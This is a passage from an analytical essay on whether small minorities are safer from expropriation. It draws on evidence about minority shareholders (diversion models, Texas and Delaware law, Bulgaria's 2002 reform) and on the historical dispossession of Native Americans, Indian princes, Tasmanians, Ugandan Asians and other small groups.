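| Minority's combined stake | Share of profits diverted if k = 4 | Controller's yearly gain, after costs | Value of k at which the minority would lose 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | $2m | 4 |
| 20% | 5% | $500,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.25% | $31,250 | 0.5 |
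| 1% | 0.25% | $1,250 | 0.1 |

A smaller minority is safer here even though W is not in the calculation. A controller who owns 95% takes 95 cents of every diverted dollar from itself but still pays the cost of diverting the whole dollar. Its gain falls with the square of the minority's stake, so it gains only one sixty-fourth as much from cheating a minority one-eighth as large. A fixed cost of $50,000 a year would fully protect the 5% minority.

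The stake in this formula is the minority's combined stake. A retiree with 100 shares owns the same fraction of the company whether the family has 20% of it or 95%. If k is 4, she loses 20% of her dividends in the first case and 1.25% in the second. The small size of her own holding doesn't protect her, because the controller diverts profits from all the shares at once.

### What share prices show

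La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large companies in 27 rich economies, choosing companies in which somebody controlled more than 10% of the votes. They could not observe diversion directly, so they used Tobin's q, which compares the market value of a company's assets with their replacement cost. In practice, they used the assets' value in the accounts as the replacement cost. If investors expect the controller to divert profits, they should pay less for the shares.

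In countries with English-style common law, which generally protects minority shareholders better, q was about 0.28 higher, other things being equal. In other countries, raising the controller's ownership from 20% to 30% was associated with an increase of only 0.026. At that rate, going from no ownership to full ownership would add about 0.26, which is still less than the difference associated with common law. The ownership estimate was only weakly significant, and common law countries differ from the rest in many ways besides company law. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, legal protection (k) matters more to a shrinking minority than the controller's ownership (a).

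The controller's share of the profits can be much smaller than its share of the votes. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, give the example of a family that owns 11% of one company, which in turn owns 21% of another. They count the family as controlling 11% of the votes in the second company, because that is the weakest link in the chain, though it receives only about 2% of the profits. If 11% of the votes is enough to run the company, each dollar the family diverts costs it about two cents in dividends. If k is 4, it would divert 24% of the profits.

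Claessens and colleagues used 1996 data on 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies, where such chains are common, to compare each company's market value with its value in the accounts. The ratio averaged about 1.4. It was about 0.07 higher when the largest shareholder owned ten percentage points more of the profits, and about 0.10 lower when the gap between that shareholder's control and ownership was ten points wider. The second relationship was negative in all eight economies, but statistically significant in only four.

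Both results fit the model, but they may have other explanations. Families may keep larger stakes in the companies they know to be good. They could also be selling shares when the price is too high while keeping control, but Claessens and colleagues thought this unlikely because ownership changes slowly.

The sample also contains few very small minorities. The largest shareholder controlled at least 40% of the votes in only 23% of the companies. In the raw averages, valuations were highest where the largest shareholder owned 51–55%, and lower above that. This pattern may be due to chance, given the small numbers, but it doesn't support the idea that minorities keep getting safer as their stakes shrink towards zero.

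### Rights that depend on the size of the stake

The model treats k as a feature of the country, but many legal protections depend on how much of the company a shareholder owns. If a minority's stake falls from 40% to 5% and k falls from 4 to 0.5, the minority loses 10% of its dividends, the same as before. If k falls below 0.5, it loses a larger share.

As their share falls, minority shareholders lose voting power first. A British company needs 75% of the votes cast to change its constitution, so shareholders with more than a quarter can block a change. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a majority of the shares is usually enough to approve a merger, so a controlling shareholder with 51% already has the votes.

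As their share falls, minority shareholders can also lose the right to bring a derivative suit. In such a suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require a minimum stake of up to 3% to bring one (*Texas Business Organizations Code*, FindLaw).

Southwest Airlines adopted the maximum two days after the law took effect. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of its roughly 491 million shares, had already written to the board to complain about its decision to end free checked bags. He sued that July. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because he did not own the almost 15 million shares he needed to qualify, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026).

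Gibson Dunn, a law firm, had filed a brief for business groups in support of this outcome, arguing that companies need protection from meritless suits by people with almost nothing at stake. Gusinsky did have almost nothing at stake, since winning $100m for Southwest would have raised the value of his own shares by about $20. The Texas Lawbook reports that he had filed more than thirty earlier shareholder suits. But nearly all of the $100m would have belonged to other shareholders. A suit that is worth little to the plaintiff may therefore be valuable to them, and the threshold blocks good suits of this kind along with bad ones.

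The same rule protects directors at far more valuable companies. Tesla has also adopted the 3% threshold, and *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* (Sautter and Baheti, 2026) values 3% of Tesla at about $42bn. The median holding among American families who own shares directly is about $15,000, so it would take some 2.8 million such families to reach the threshold. Because the rule depends entirely on the relative stake, an investor with $10bn of Tesla shares could not sue alone, while one with $2m of shares in a $50m company with the same threshold could.

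Small shareholders may pool their shares, but Sautter and Baheti doubt that many will manage it. Most American shares are registered in brokers' names, and a shareholder can find the other owners only through the company. Texas also lets a company withhold its records from a shareholder who expects to sue it.

In India, small shareholders can band together instead of meeting a minimum stake. A hundred shareholders, or a tenth of all shareholders if that is fewer, can ask a tribunal to stop the people in charge from oppressing the minority. But they still have to find one another and show mistreatment serious enough to justify closing the company down. Even the largest minority shareholder in Tata Sons, the holding company of India's biggest business group, had to argue in several courts about whether it owned enough to be heard.

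Companies can also stop shareholders from sharing the cost of a lawsuit, which may matter more to small owners than a formal threshold. The terms of SpaceX's public share offering prohibit investor class actions and send disputes to arbitration or a Texas business court, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers told Law360 they expected court challenges and that SpaceX might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

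Delaware has weakened some protections for minority holdings of every size. Under a 2024 court ruling, a controller who wanted to shield a deal with its own company from close review needed the approval of both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Since a 2025 law, either approval can be enough for deals that do not take the company private, as Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21, Confirming Statutory Safe Harbors* explains. The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports. Delaware has also largely excluded emails and texts from the records that shareholders can inspect, which makes it harder for them to learn about diversion. These changes lower k, but by no more for a 5% minority than for a 40% one.

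### When the minority has to leave

Shareholders can be forced out if their stake becomes small enough. In Delaware, a parent company that owns at least 90% of a subsidiary can merge with it and remove the other shareholders without a vote of the subsidiary's board or shareholders, according to Vivona in *Chancery Court Addresses Appraisal Rights in Delaware Short-Form Mergers*. The removed shareholders get appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to decide what their shares were worth. As with other small claims, this helps only if the amount at stake is large enough to cover the cost of the case.

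A Delaware controller with less than 90% can also force the others out by using its majority to approve an ordinary merger that pays them in cash. But courts may then examine whether the deal was fair. To avoid that review, the controller needs the approval of both the independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders, which it would not need if it held 90% or more.

Britain's Companies Act of 2006 also uses 90%, but a bidder can force the remaining shareholders to sell only after acquiring 90% of the shares it made an offer for, excluding those it already had. If it starts with half of the company, it must acquire nine-tenths of the other half, which brings its stake to 95%. The remaining shareholders can make the bidder buy their shares once it has 90% of the whole company. If this bidder ends up with 92%, they can therefore require it to buy their shares, but it cannot force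 them to sell.

The European Union's 2004 takeover directive allows a bidder for all of a company's shares to force the remaining shareholders to sell. Each country chooses between a test like the British one and a requirement that the bidder own 90% of the whole company, which the country can raise to 95%. Once the bidder meets the country's test, the remaining shareholders can also demand that it buy their shares at a fair price.

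This right to leave is a protection the minority gains by becoming smaller. It is valuable to an owner too small to influence the company, because few people may want to buy shares in a company that someone else almost completely owns. A shareholder who cannot sell has to keep trusting the controller.

How each rule counts shares matters as much as the percentage it sets. A threshold based on the whole company gets harder for the minority to meet as its stake falls. A vote among the minority alone works as well at 5% as at 40%, although a controller may find it easier to win over a few shareholders or have a friendly party buy enough shares to decide the vote.

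### Bulgaria before and after a change in the law

In 1998, the Bulgarian government privatised about a thousand companies and listed them on the stock exchange, at a time when little stopped controlling shareholders from exploiting minority ones. Bernard Black, an American law professor, told Kellogg Insight in *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes* that investors realised they could get control cheaply and then "dilute or squeeze out the minority shareholders for next to nothing".

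Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, followed 822 of these companies. Within a few years, 560 had either left the exchange or issued a large block of new shares, in most cases at the minority's expense. At Shvedski Kibrit, the largest shareholder's stake rose from 58% to 95% in one year, and the company left the exchange the next.

A forced buyout was supposed to pay at least the average market price over the previous three months. Controllers could lower that average by first issuing cheap shares, or by trading shares with their associates at a low price. In seven examples, suspicious trades were priced on average 81% below other trades and made up 89% of the volume, which reduced the average price by about 72%. If nobody had traded the shares for three months, the company could leave the exchange without offering minority shareholders anything, and 386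 companies did so.

Small shareholders had a right to buy some of the new shares at the same low price, but this right was hard to use and often not worth using. Someone who expects the controller to force her out at $8 a share will not pay $10 for more shares, even if they are worth $28.

In 2002, Bulgaria made companies that issued new shares give every shareholder a right to buy them, which shareholders could sell on the exchange. A controlling shareholder could take the company off the exchange only after reaching 90% ownership, and needed both the regulator and most of the minority to approve the offer price. The table compares share issues and buyout offers before and after these changes.

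| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its entitlement to new shares that the minority bought | About none | 79–98% |
| Average premium over the market price in buyout offers | 12% | 74% |
| Median premium | 0.1% | 42% |
| Average price offered per dollar of the company's yearly sales | $0.15 | $0.65 |

The price data cover only 10 offers before the reform and 21 after it. The evidence on new shares is stronger, because Atanasov and colleagues had a comparison group. Companies that had already left the exchange were not subject to the new law, and their minority shareholders did no better after 2002 than before.

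Controllers seem to have responded to the reform by diverting profits instead. Atanasov and colleagues estimated how likely each company had been to dilute its minority shareholders or leave the exchange under the old rules. After the reform, profits fell at the riskier companies relative to the safer ones. A company whose risk was one standard deviation higher lost about five percentage points of return on assets, when the average return was 4%. Yet the riskier companies' share prices rose sharply relative to the others', so investors evidently thought that minority shareholders had gained overall.

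In one estimate from before the reform, companies with a private majority owner were about 16 percentage points more likely to leave the exchange than otherwise similar companies. But the likelihood of leaving fell by about six points for every ten-point increase in the largest owner's lead over the second largest. This would be expected if a majority made it possible to remove minority shareholders and a smaller minority made it less rewarding. The evidence is only suggestive, because neither pattern held for dilution and a second model, based on voting power, showed no clear effect on departures.

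### Prices in American buyouts

Minority shareholders in the United States have usually received much better prices than those in Bulgaria did before 2002. Thomas Bates, Michael Lemmon and James Linck found in 2006 that, on average, minority shareholders in American freeze-outs received more than their proportional share of the value investors expected the deals to create. Guhan Subramanian found that premiums were lower when the controller made its offer directly to shareholders than when it used a merger. Delaware's courts reviewed direct offers less strictly at the time. That difference fits the Bulgarian evidence that the law has a large effect on the price.

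An offer above the market price may still be unfair. If investors already expect the controller to divert profits, the market price will be too low, and a generous premium may only make up for that. Controllers can also time their purchase for when the shares are temporarily cheap. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello conclude in *Law and Tunneling* that tunnelling in the United States is limited overall, but that complicated transactions and excessive pay in shares can escape both the law and informal restraints.

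### A yearly temptation and a single purchase

The company in the diversion model, which earns $100m a year, might be worth $1bn. With a 40% minority and a k of 4, the controller gains $2m a year by diverting profits, worth $20m today at an interest rate of 10%. With a 5% minority, the controller's gains are worth only about $310,000 today.

Suppose the controller can instead force the minority to sell at 80% of what its shares are worth. The controller would gain $80m from the 40% minority and $10m from the 5% minority. This gain falls in proportion to the minority's stake, while the gain from diversion falls with the square of the stake. A controller with little reason to cheat a 5% minority on its dividends might therefore still want to buy it out.

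In Delaware, a controller that wants to remove a 40% minority usually has to win the minority's approval or risk a court's review of the whole deal. It can remove a 5% minority with a few documents, but must then pay shareholders who seek appraisal whatever the court awards them.

A controller may want to buy out the minority even at full price, because having outside shareholders means holding public meetings, publishing accounts and following the exchange's rules. Suppose a company worth $1bn spends $3m a year on this. The total is the same whether the minority holds 5% or 40%, but it comes to $60,000 a year per million dollars of minority shares at 5%, and $7,500 at 40%. As with the tiny shares of Indian land, keeping the smallest owners can cost more than removing them.

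A shareholder who is bought out at full value loses her stake in the company and any gains that she expected but the buyer did not, though she can invest the money elsewhere. For a very small minority, the rules for setting the buyout price matter far more than the rules against diverting profits.

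## What happened to small peoples and their land

A shareholder forced out by the majority can usually ask a court to value her shares. But for most of the nineteenth century, a Native American tribe that gave up land had only one lawful buyer, the United States government, which also commanded the army and wrote the law. The country's population grew from about 4 million in 1790 to 76 million in 1900, while the Native population fell to roughly a quarter of a million, or 0.3% of the total. If weak owners become safer as their share becomes negligible, the tribes should have lost land more slowly towards the end of the century.

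### Buying land and fighting for it

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, ask why settlers sometimes bought land and sometimes fought for it. According to The American Conservative's summary, they argue that people choose whichever is cheaper. Better weapons make fighting cheaper. Bargaining is cheaper when neighbouring tribes agree on who owns the land, because the buyer then knows whom to pay.

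Suppose a valley is worth $100,000 to settlers and $60,000 to the tribe that lives there, and a fight would cost each side $10,000. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $40,000 to the settlers, so they would pay up to $60,000 for the land instead. Fighting is worth $20,000 to the tribe, so any price between $20,000 and $60,000 suits both. If the settlers' chance rises to 90% and everybody knows it, the settlers will pay no more than $20,000, and the tribe does better to accept almost any price than to fight. The settlers' greater strength lowers the price without causing a war.

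A war can start if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the tribe still thinks its chances are even, it will hold out for at least $20,000, which is the most the settlers will pay. But if a federal army does the fighting at the taxpayers' expense, the settlers will pay at most $10,000, so the tribe will refuse and the settlers will send for the army. The settlers' part of R in the taking condition has fallen to zero, although the country still pays R.

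In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the U.S. government signed far more treaties with tribes than it fought battles with them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Settlers who wanted land then usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The United States established a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, and over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties. Terry Anderson later estimated that the Mexican War added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25, as Birzer (2017) reports in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*. Anderson also argued that fighting benefits the careers and budgets of a permanent army's officers and officials.

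But the two wars changed more than the army. Victory over Mexico gave the United States about half a million square miles of new territory, home to many peoples it had never dealt with, and railways and settlers spread across the plains after the Civil War. Congress also ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, so the later count of treaties is zero regardless of whether either side wanted them, although the government kept making written agreements with tribes under another name. The army's growth may explain part of the increase in fighting, but how much can't be determined from the counts.

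The fighting was frequent but mostly small in scale. In *Military-Indian Conflict*, Wooster counts more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes between the army and Native Americans up to 1900. The army acknowledged over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing in these engagements, an average of around three in each.

### Sales under pressure

George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying tribal land would cost less than fighting for it, and the government paid for most of what it acquired. By the twentieth century, it had paid about $800m, according to the Independent Institute. But in the early nineteenth century, tribes in the Ohio and Illinois country often received two cents an acre or less for land that the government then sold for at least two dollars.

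Prices were low partly because private citizens could not get valid title by buying from a tribe, a rule the Supreme Court confirmed in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. Two speculators bidding against each other might have pushed the price up to a dollar. Officials also bribed chiefs, bought land from one tribe that another claimed, and made threats. Andrew Jackson threatened the Choctaws with war while negotiating for their land in 1820.

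In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less in its treaties. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model how this could work in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, then the tribe chooses how much to resist, and then the government makes an offer. Settlers use more violence when it costs them less and when resistance costs the tribe more. Violence here includes settling in ways that spread disease and drive off game, which can hurt a tribe long before the government makes an offer.

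The model also predicts that outright seizure is less likely when a tribe depends more on trade with settlers, because the tribe values what the settlers offer. In practice, such a tribe may stay at peace and still give up its land for little in return.

Very small tribes were in a particularly weak position. By 1803 the Kaskaskias numbered about thirty people. They had powerful enemies, and their land was too valuable for others to ignore, but they were too few to defend it. That year they ceded much of southern Illinois, partly in return for American protection.

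Land could therefore change hands by force, by a law that gave it to somebody else, or by a sale that the owners accepted because they feared something worse. A count of battles captures only the first, and tribes lost a great deal of land after the battles stopped.

### Losing land by law

Congress passed the General Allotment Act, usually called the Dawes Act, in 1887, when Native Americans were about 0.4% of the population and hardly any could still fight the army. Officials divided reservations that tribes had held in common and gave each head of a family up to 160 acres. The government then treated the remaining land as surplus and opened much of it to settlers. Supporters believed that private farms would turn Native Americans into ordinary citizens, and many settlers simply wanted the land.

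Tribal holdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, by the usual estimate. About 60 million acres of the loss was land that tribes ceded or the government declared surplus. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could dispose of such land even if a treaty required the tribe's consent. Individual owners lost most of the rest, roughly 27 million acres. The government had barred them from selling for 25 years, but a 1906 law let officials lift the restriction early. The land then became taxable, and many owners sold it to pay debts or lost it for unpaid taxes. Those who kept their plots left them to growing numbers of heirs, which produced the tiny shares at issue in *Hodel v. Irving*.

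Estimates for three other years make it possible to see whether the losses slowed.

| Year | Tribal land (millions of acres) | Average yearly loss since the previous date | As a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 156 | | |
| 1890 | 104 | 5.8 million acres | 4.4% |
| 1900 | 78 | 2.6 million acres | 2.8% |
| 1934 | 48 | 0.9 million acres | 1.4% |

The losses did slow, even in proportion to the land that was left, but this may not be because shrinking holdings become safer. Settlers had taken the best land first, and by the government's own estimate in 1934, nearly half of the remaining 48 million acres was desert or semi-desert. Farm prices had also collapsed after 1920, so settlers wanted less land of any kind. In the taking condition, h had fallen, which can explain the slower losses without any change in h/W.

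Congress ended allotment in 1934 because its opinion of the policy had changed. Officials had spent years documenting the poverty that allotment caused, and the new commissioner of Indian affairs, John Collier, wanted tribes to govern themselves. This change in V came after tribes had lost about two-thirds of the land they held in 1887.

### How much land tribes lost in total

The most comprehensive estimate, from the 2021 paper *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, covers losses from the earliest records to the present. Farrell, Burow and colleagues combined treaties, court records, tribes' own archives and other sources to match each tribe's historical land in the contiguous United States with its land today.

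Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres and now have a recognised presence on about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%. The fall is 98.9% if shared land is counted once for each tribe that used it. Of the tribes in the data, 42.1% have no recognised land. Those that still have some hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, but the median is 0.4%, so a few tribes that kept much more raise the average.

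These figures depend on how one measures land. Exact historical boundaries often did not exist, so Farrell and colleagues recorded whether a tribe had been present in each modern county. A tribe that used one valley can count as having had the whole county, which makes the loss look larger. Missing records make the loss look smaller, because they leave out land that tribes used. The present-day figure also includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma, where tribes do not own most of the land.

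The study compares only two periods, so it cannot show when the losses slowed, but it suggests that tribes were often left with worse land. Their present land gets nearly 23% less rain than their former land and is 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas basins. Planning probably explains little of the difference in oil and gas, since the government moved many tribes before anybody knew where the oil was.

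### Few people with valuable land

In the 1950s, Congress began ending the federal government's special relationship with selected tribes, a policy known as termination. Members became subject to ordinary state law, and their land lost its federal protection and tax exemption. Congress terminated 109 tribes and bands, with about 11,500 members and 1.4 million acres. Those members made up less than 0.01 percent of a national population of more than 150 million.

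Two tribes with valuable forests, the Klamath of Oregon and the Menominee of Wisconsin, held about four-fifths of the land that lost federal trust protection under the termination policy of the 1950s and 1960s. Congress chose them for termination partly because they were well off and so seemed able to manage without federal help. The Klamath had about 2,100 members and 860,000 acres. Most members took cash, about $43,000 each, and the federal government turned much of their forest into a national forest. The Menominee kept their land in a company, but had to sell lakeside plots to outsiders to pay their new taxes. Congress restored the Menominee's federal status in 1973 and the Klamath's in 1986, but the Klamath did not get their forest back.

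The Osage of Oklahoma were in greater danger because their wealth was easier to steal. About 2,200 people shared the income from the oil under their reservation. In 1923 that income passed $30m, or some $13,000 each. Courts appointed guardians to manage many Osage people's money, and some guardians stole it. Other outsiders married into Osage families and murdered their new relatives to inherit their shares of the oil income. In 1925, Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting shares from anyone of at least half Osage descent, which removed much of the reward for killing them.

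In Alaska, the discovery of oil strengthened the owners' position. In 1955 the Supreme Court had ruled against an Alaskan people, deciding that the Constitution did not require the government to pay for land a tribe merely occupied. But oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968 and paid the state $900m for leases the next year. They needed a pipeline across land that Native villages claimed, and the federal government had frozen most transfers of public land until those claims were settled.

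In 1971 Congress gave corporations owned by Alaska Natives 44 million acres, about an eighth of the state, and $962.5m. In return, it ended Native claims to the rest of the state, for about $3 an acre. Having learned from allotment, Congress barred shareholders from selling their shares for twenty years, and later extended the ban unless shareholders voted to lift it.

Alaska Natives were a much smaller part of the country than the tribes Jackson had threatened, and they did far better. The settlement money came to less than a thousandth of one year's national income, which fits the view that rich states can easily afford concessions. But Congress had been able to afford it for years without acting, and the oil companies' impatience gave it a reason to settle quickly. Although the Natives' share of total wealth was tiny, growth elsewhere in the economy had made their ability to cause delay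 more valuable.

### Princes, Cherokees and Tasmanians

Guive Assadi argues that even conquerors with much better technology seldom take everything. One of his examples is British India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. More than 500 princely states, covering about two-fifths of the subcontinent, survived until independence.

The history of those states supports him better than he says. In the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 it took the large kingdom of Awadh, claiming that its ruler governed badly. A great rebellion broke out the next year. Officials concluded that annexation had made enemies and that loyal princes had helped to contain the revolt, and in 1858 the Crown promised to take no more territory. This is good evidence for the systemic risk q, but the British gave that risk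 enough weight only after a rebellion. They also needed the princes, who governed a large population at little expense to the Raj.

The princes fared worse once nobody needed them. Independent India absorbed their states, taking Hyderabad by force in 1948, and promised the former rulers yearly payments under the constitution. By 1970 these payments were a tiny part of the budget, but Parliament abolished them in 1971 because Indira Gandhi's government had made the princes' privileges a symbol of inequality. The small size of the payments did not protect them, because the government gained politically from ending them however little money it saved.

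Assadi's second example is the removal of the Cherokees from Georgia. Thomas Jefferson had wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and then give up most of what remained. Assadi told Filan that this would have been "a semi-coerced sale", but he considers it economically rational. He thinks Jackson's decision to break the government's promises was not economically rational, because it gave other tribes less reason to negotiate.

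Historians distinguish less sharply between Jefferson and Jackson. In 1802, Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native land claims there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson proposed letting influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts so that they would sell land to repay them. He also suggested moving tribes west of the Mississippi. Jackson's policy was harsher, but Jefferson shared its purpose.

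The evidence is mixed on whether a government suffers for breaking its promises. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842, cost the United States at least $30m and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers. Yet other tribes kept signing treaties with the government, 52 of them between 1853 and 1856, perhaps because they saw no better choice. Removal may well have been a bad bargain for the country as a whole, but a seizure can still profit the people who demand it. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens in a lottery, and federal taxpayers paid for the soldiers.

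Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest example of a rational total expropriation. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the absence of any Tasmanian authority the British could negotiate with. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived on the island when settlers arrived in 1803. The settlers wanted its grasslands for sheep, and in the 1820s and early 1830s the two sides fought a war that killed more than 200 colonists and many more Tasmanians.

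The British could negotiate with the Aboriginal Tasmanians. In 1830, the governor sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive them onto a peninsula, but the men captured only two people. George Augustus Robinson, whom the government sent to make contact with the Tasmanians, had much more success by talking. He persuaded most of the survivors to leave, and many apparently believed they could return. About 200 went to a settlement on Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. Only 47 were left when it closed in 1847. Many Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who had children with sealers and settlers.

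The lack of a government to deal with explains less than Assadi suggests. The British did reach an understanding with the Tasmanians, but nobody could make the British honour it. The Tasmanians had few possessions and were a negligible part of the British Empire, but their land was worth a great deal to sheep farmers.

### Minorities that live by trade

A merchant's overseas contacts are harder to take over than a field, where a neighbour can grow the same crop. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, used this difference to explain why Hindus and Muslims have lived together more peacefully in some South Asian towns than in others. Muslims had advantages in medieval shipping across the Indian Ocean, so Hindus in the ports gained by trading with them.

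According to Rocking Our Priors' *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, Jha names three conditions for peace. The two groups should provide different services instead of competing, the weaker group's advantage should be hard for the stronger group to seize or copy, and the weaker group should be able to leave or stop work. A shipping network meets all three. If a port's Hindus had robbed its Muslim merchants, they would have gained some ships and warehouses but lost the trade.

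Jha found that former medieval ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns between 1850 and 1950, even though their populations were more mixed. They were still half as prone as other towns between 1950 and 1995. Europeans had ended Muslims' dominance of overseas trade about two centuries before 1850, and Jha attributes the lasting peace to local institutions that had grown up around that trade. This is encouraging for Assadi's hope that protection can outlast usefulness, though Muslims in these towns kept working and remained useful to some extent after losing their special advantage in trade.

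A moneylender's assets are much easier to take, at least for the people who owe him money. Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2020) studied attacks on Jews between 1800 and 1927 in and around the Pale of Settlement, the region where most of the Russian Empire's Jews had to live. They found that pogroms broke out when crop failures coincided with political turmoil, but not when crops failed in calmer times. These pogroms occurred mainly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade.

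Their explanation is that peasants normally valued these services too much to attack the people who provided them. Suppose a peasant owes 50 roubles and expects future loans to be worth 10 roubles a year to him. If a rouble next year is worth 90 kopecks today, those loans are worth 90 roubles, more than his debt, so he has reason to keep the lender in business. If turmoil makes the future so uncertain that next year's rouble is worth only 50 kopecks, the loans are worth 10 roubles, and he gains by destroying the debt. The attackers did not target only moneylenders, and most Jews in the region were poor.

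Uganda's government took the property of the country's South Asian minority outright. South Asians were about 1% of the population, received perhaps a fifth of national income, and ran much of the country's trade and industry. In August 1972, the dictator Idi Amin gave most of them ninety days to leave. Britain took in about 27,000. Amin's government distributed more than 5,600 of their businesses, farms and estates, many to soldiers and other supporters.

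Ugandan Asians met some of Jha's conditions. Few other Ugandans were in a position to take over their work, and many had British passports. But shops and factories are easy to seize, even if they are hard to run, and threatening to leave is useless against a ruler who wants people gone. Manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds between 1972 and 1979. Amin had taken power in a coup in 1971 and depended on the army, so rewarding his supporters at once may have mattered more to him than the factories' future output. Later governments returned many of the properties, mostly in the 1990s.

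### When a group's claim makes killing pay

Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner (2015) studied mass killing, the most extreme way of ending a group's claim. They note that about fifty episodes of large-scale killing or forced displacement of civilians have occurred since the Second World War, and that the perpetrators usually planned them carefully and did not need them to win a war. In their model, the winner of a conflict has to share income from natural resources with the losing group roughly in proportion to that group's size. Killing members of the group reduces the share the winner must give up, but the winner also loses whatever those people would have produced.

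Suppose a country of 10 million people divides $10bn of annual oil income equally, so each person receives $1,000. If each member of a minority also pays $200 a year in taxes, the rest of the country would gain $800 a year for every member who disappeared. If each paid $2,000, the rest would lose $1,000. The model therefore predicts that mass killing is most likely where resources are valuable, people produce little and the state is weak.

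The gain per victim in this example is the same for a group of 10,000 as for a group of a million, but the total gain is $8m a year in the first case and $800m in the second. Foreign sanctions that would cost the country $100m a year would protect the small group but not the large one. Fixed costs therefore protect a group with few members and a claim in proportion to its numbers. But if the 10,000 live on the oilfield and have a right to half its income, removing them would be worth about $5bn a year.

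Esteban, Morelli and Rohner also find that when one group is much larger than the other, it may be the only one willing to commit a massacre after winning. The smaller group knows this and fights harder to avoid losing. Their data also link natural resources to mass killing, though not all mass killing is for resources. Jews were less than 1% of Germany's population in 1933, and Assadi lists the Holocaust among the exterminations caused by irrational ideology. The Nazis did steal their victims' property, but they also used men and trains to kill people during a war they were losing. In the taking condition, V was far below zero, and even a very small holding does not make its owner safe from enemies who will accept losses to destroy him.

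### Groups missing from the record

People write more about massacres and expulsions than about communities left alone. Suppose a region has a thousand small groups and their neighbours dispossess a hundred of them. If historians know of 80% of the dispossessed groups but only 10% of the others, their books will describe 80 dispossessions and 90 peaceful cases. A reader would think that nearly half of small groups lose their property, when the true figure is 10%.

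Records can also understate these losses, because a people that disappeared before anyone wrote about it leaves no more trace than one that lived quietly. Farrell and colleagues warn that their data may omit smaller tribes that no government recognises. Jha's work and the study of pogroms avoid part of this problem because they compare places where violence happened with places where it did not. Famous cases such as Tasmania and Uganda are more useful for understanding how people lose their property than for estimating how often they do.

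The Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, allow a comparison between two small peoples who lived near each other. In 1858, the British built a prison colony around the harbour at Port Blair, on Great Andamanese land. Disease and fighting reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to 19 by 1961. The Sentinelese live on an island of about 60 square kilometres to the west, with no good harbour and little else that outsiders have wanted. They number perhaps 50 to 200 and attack most people who land. India forbids anyone to approach, partly to protect them from disease, and they still have the whole island.
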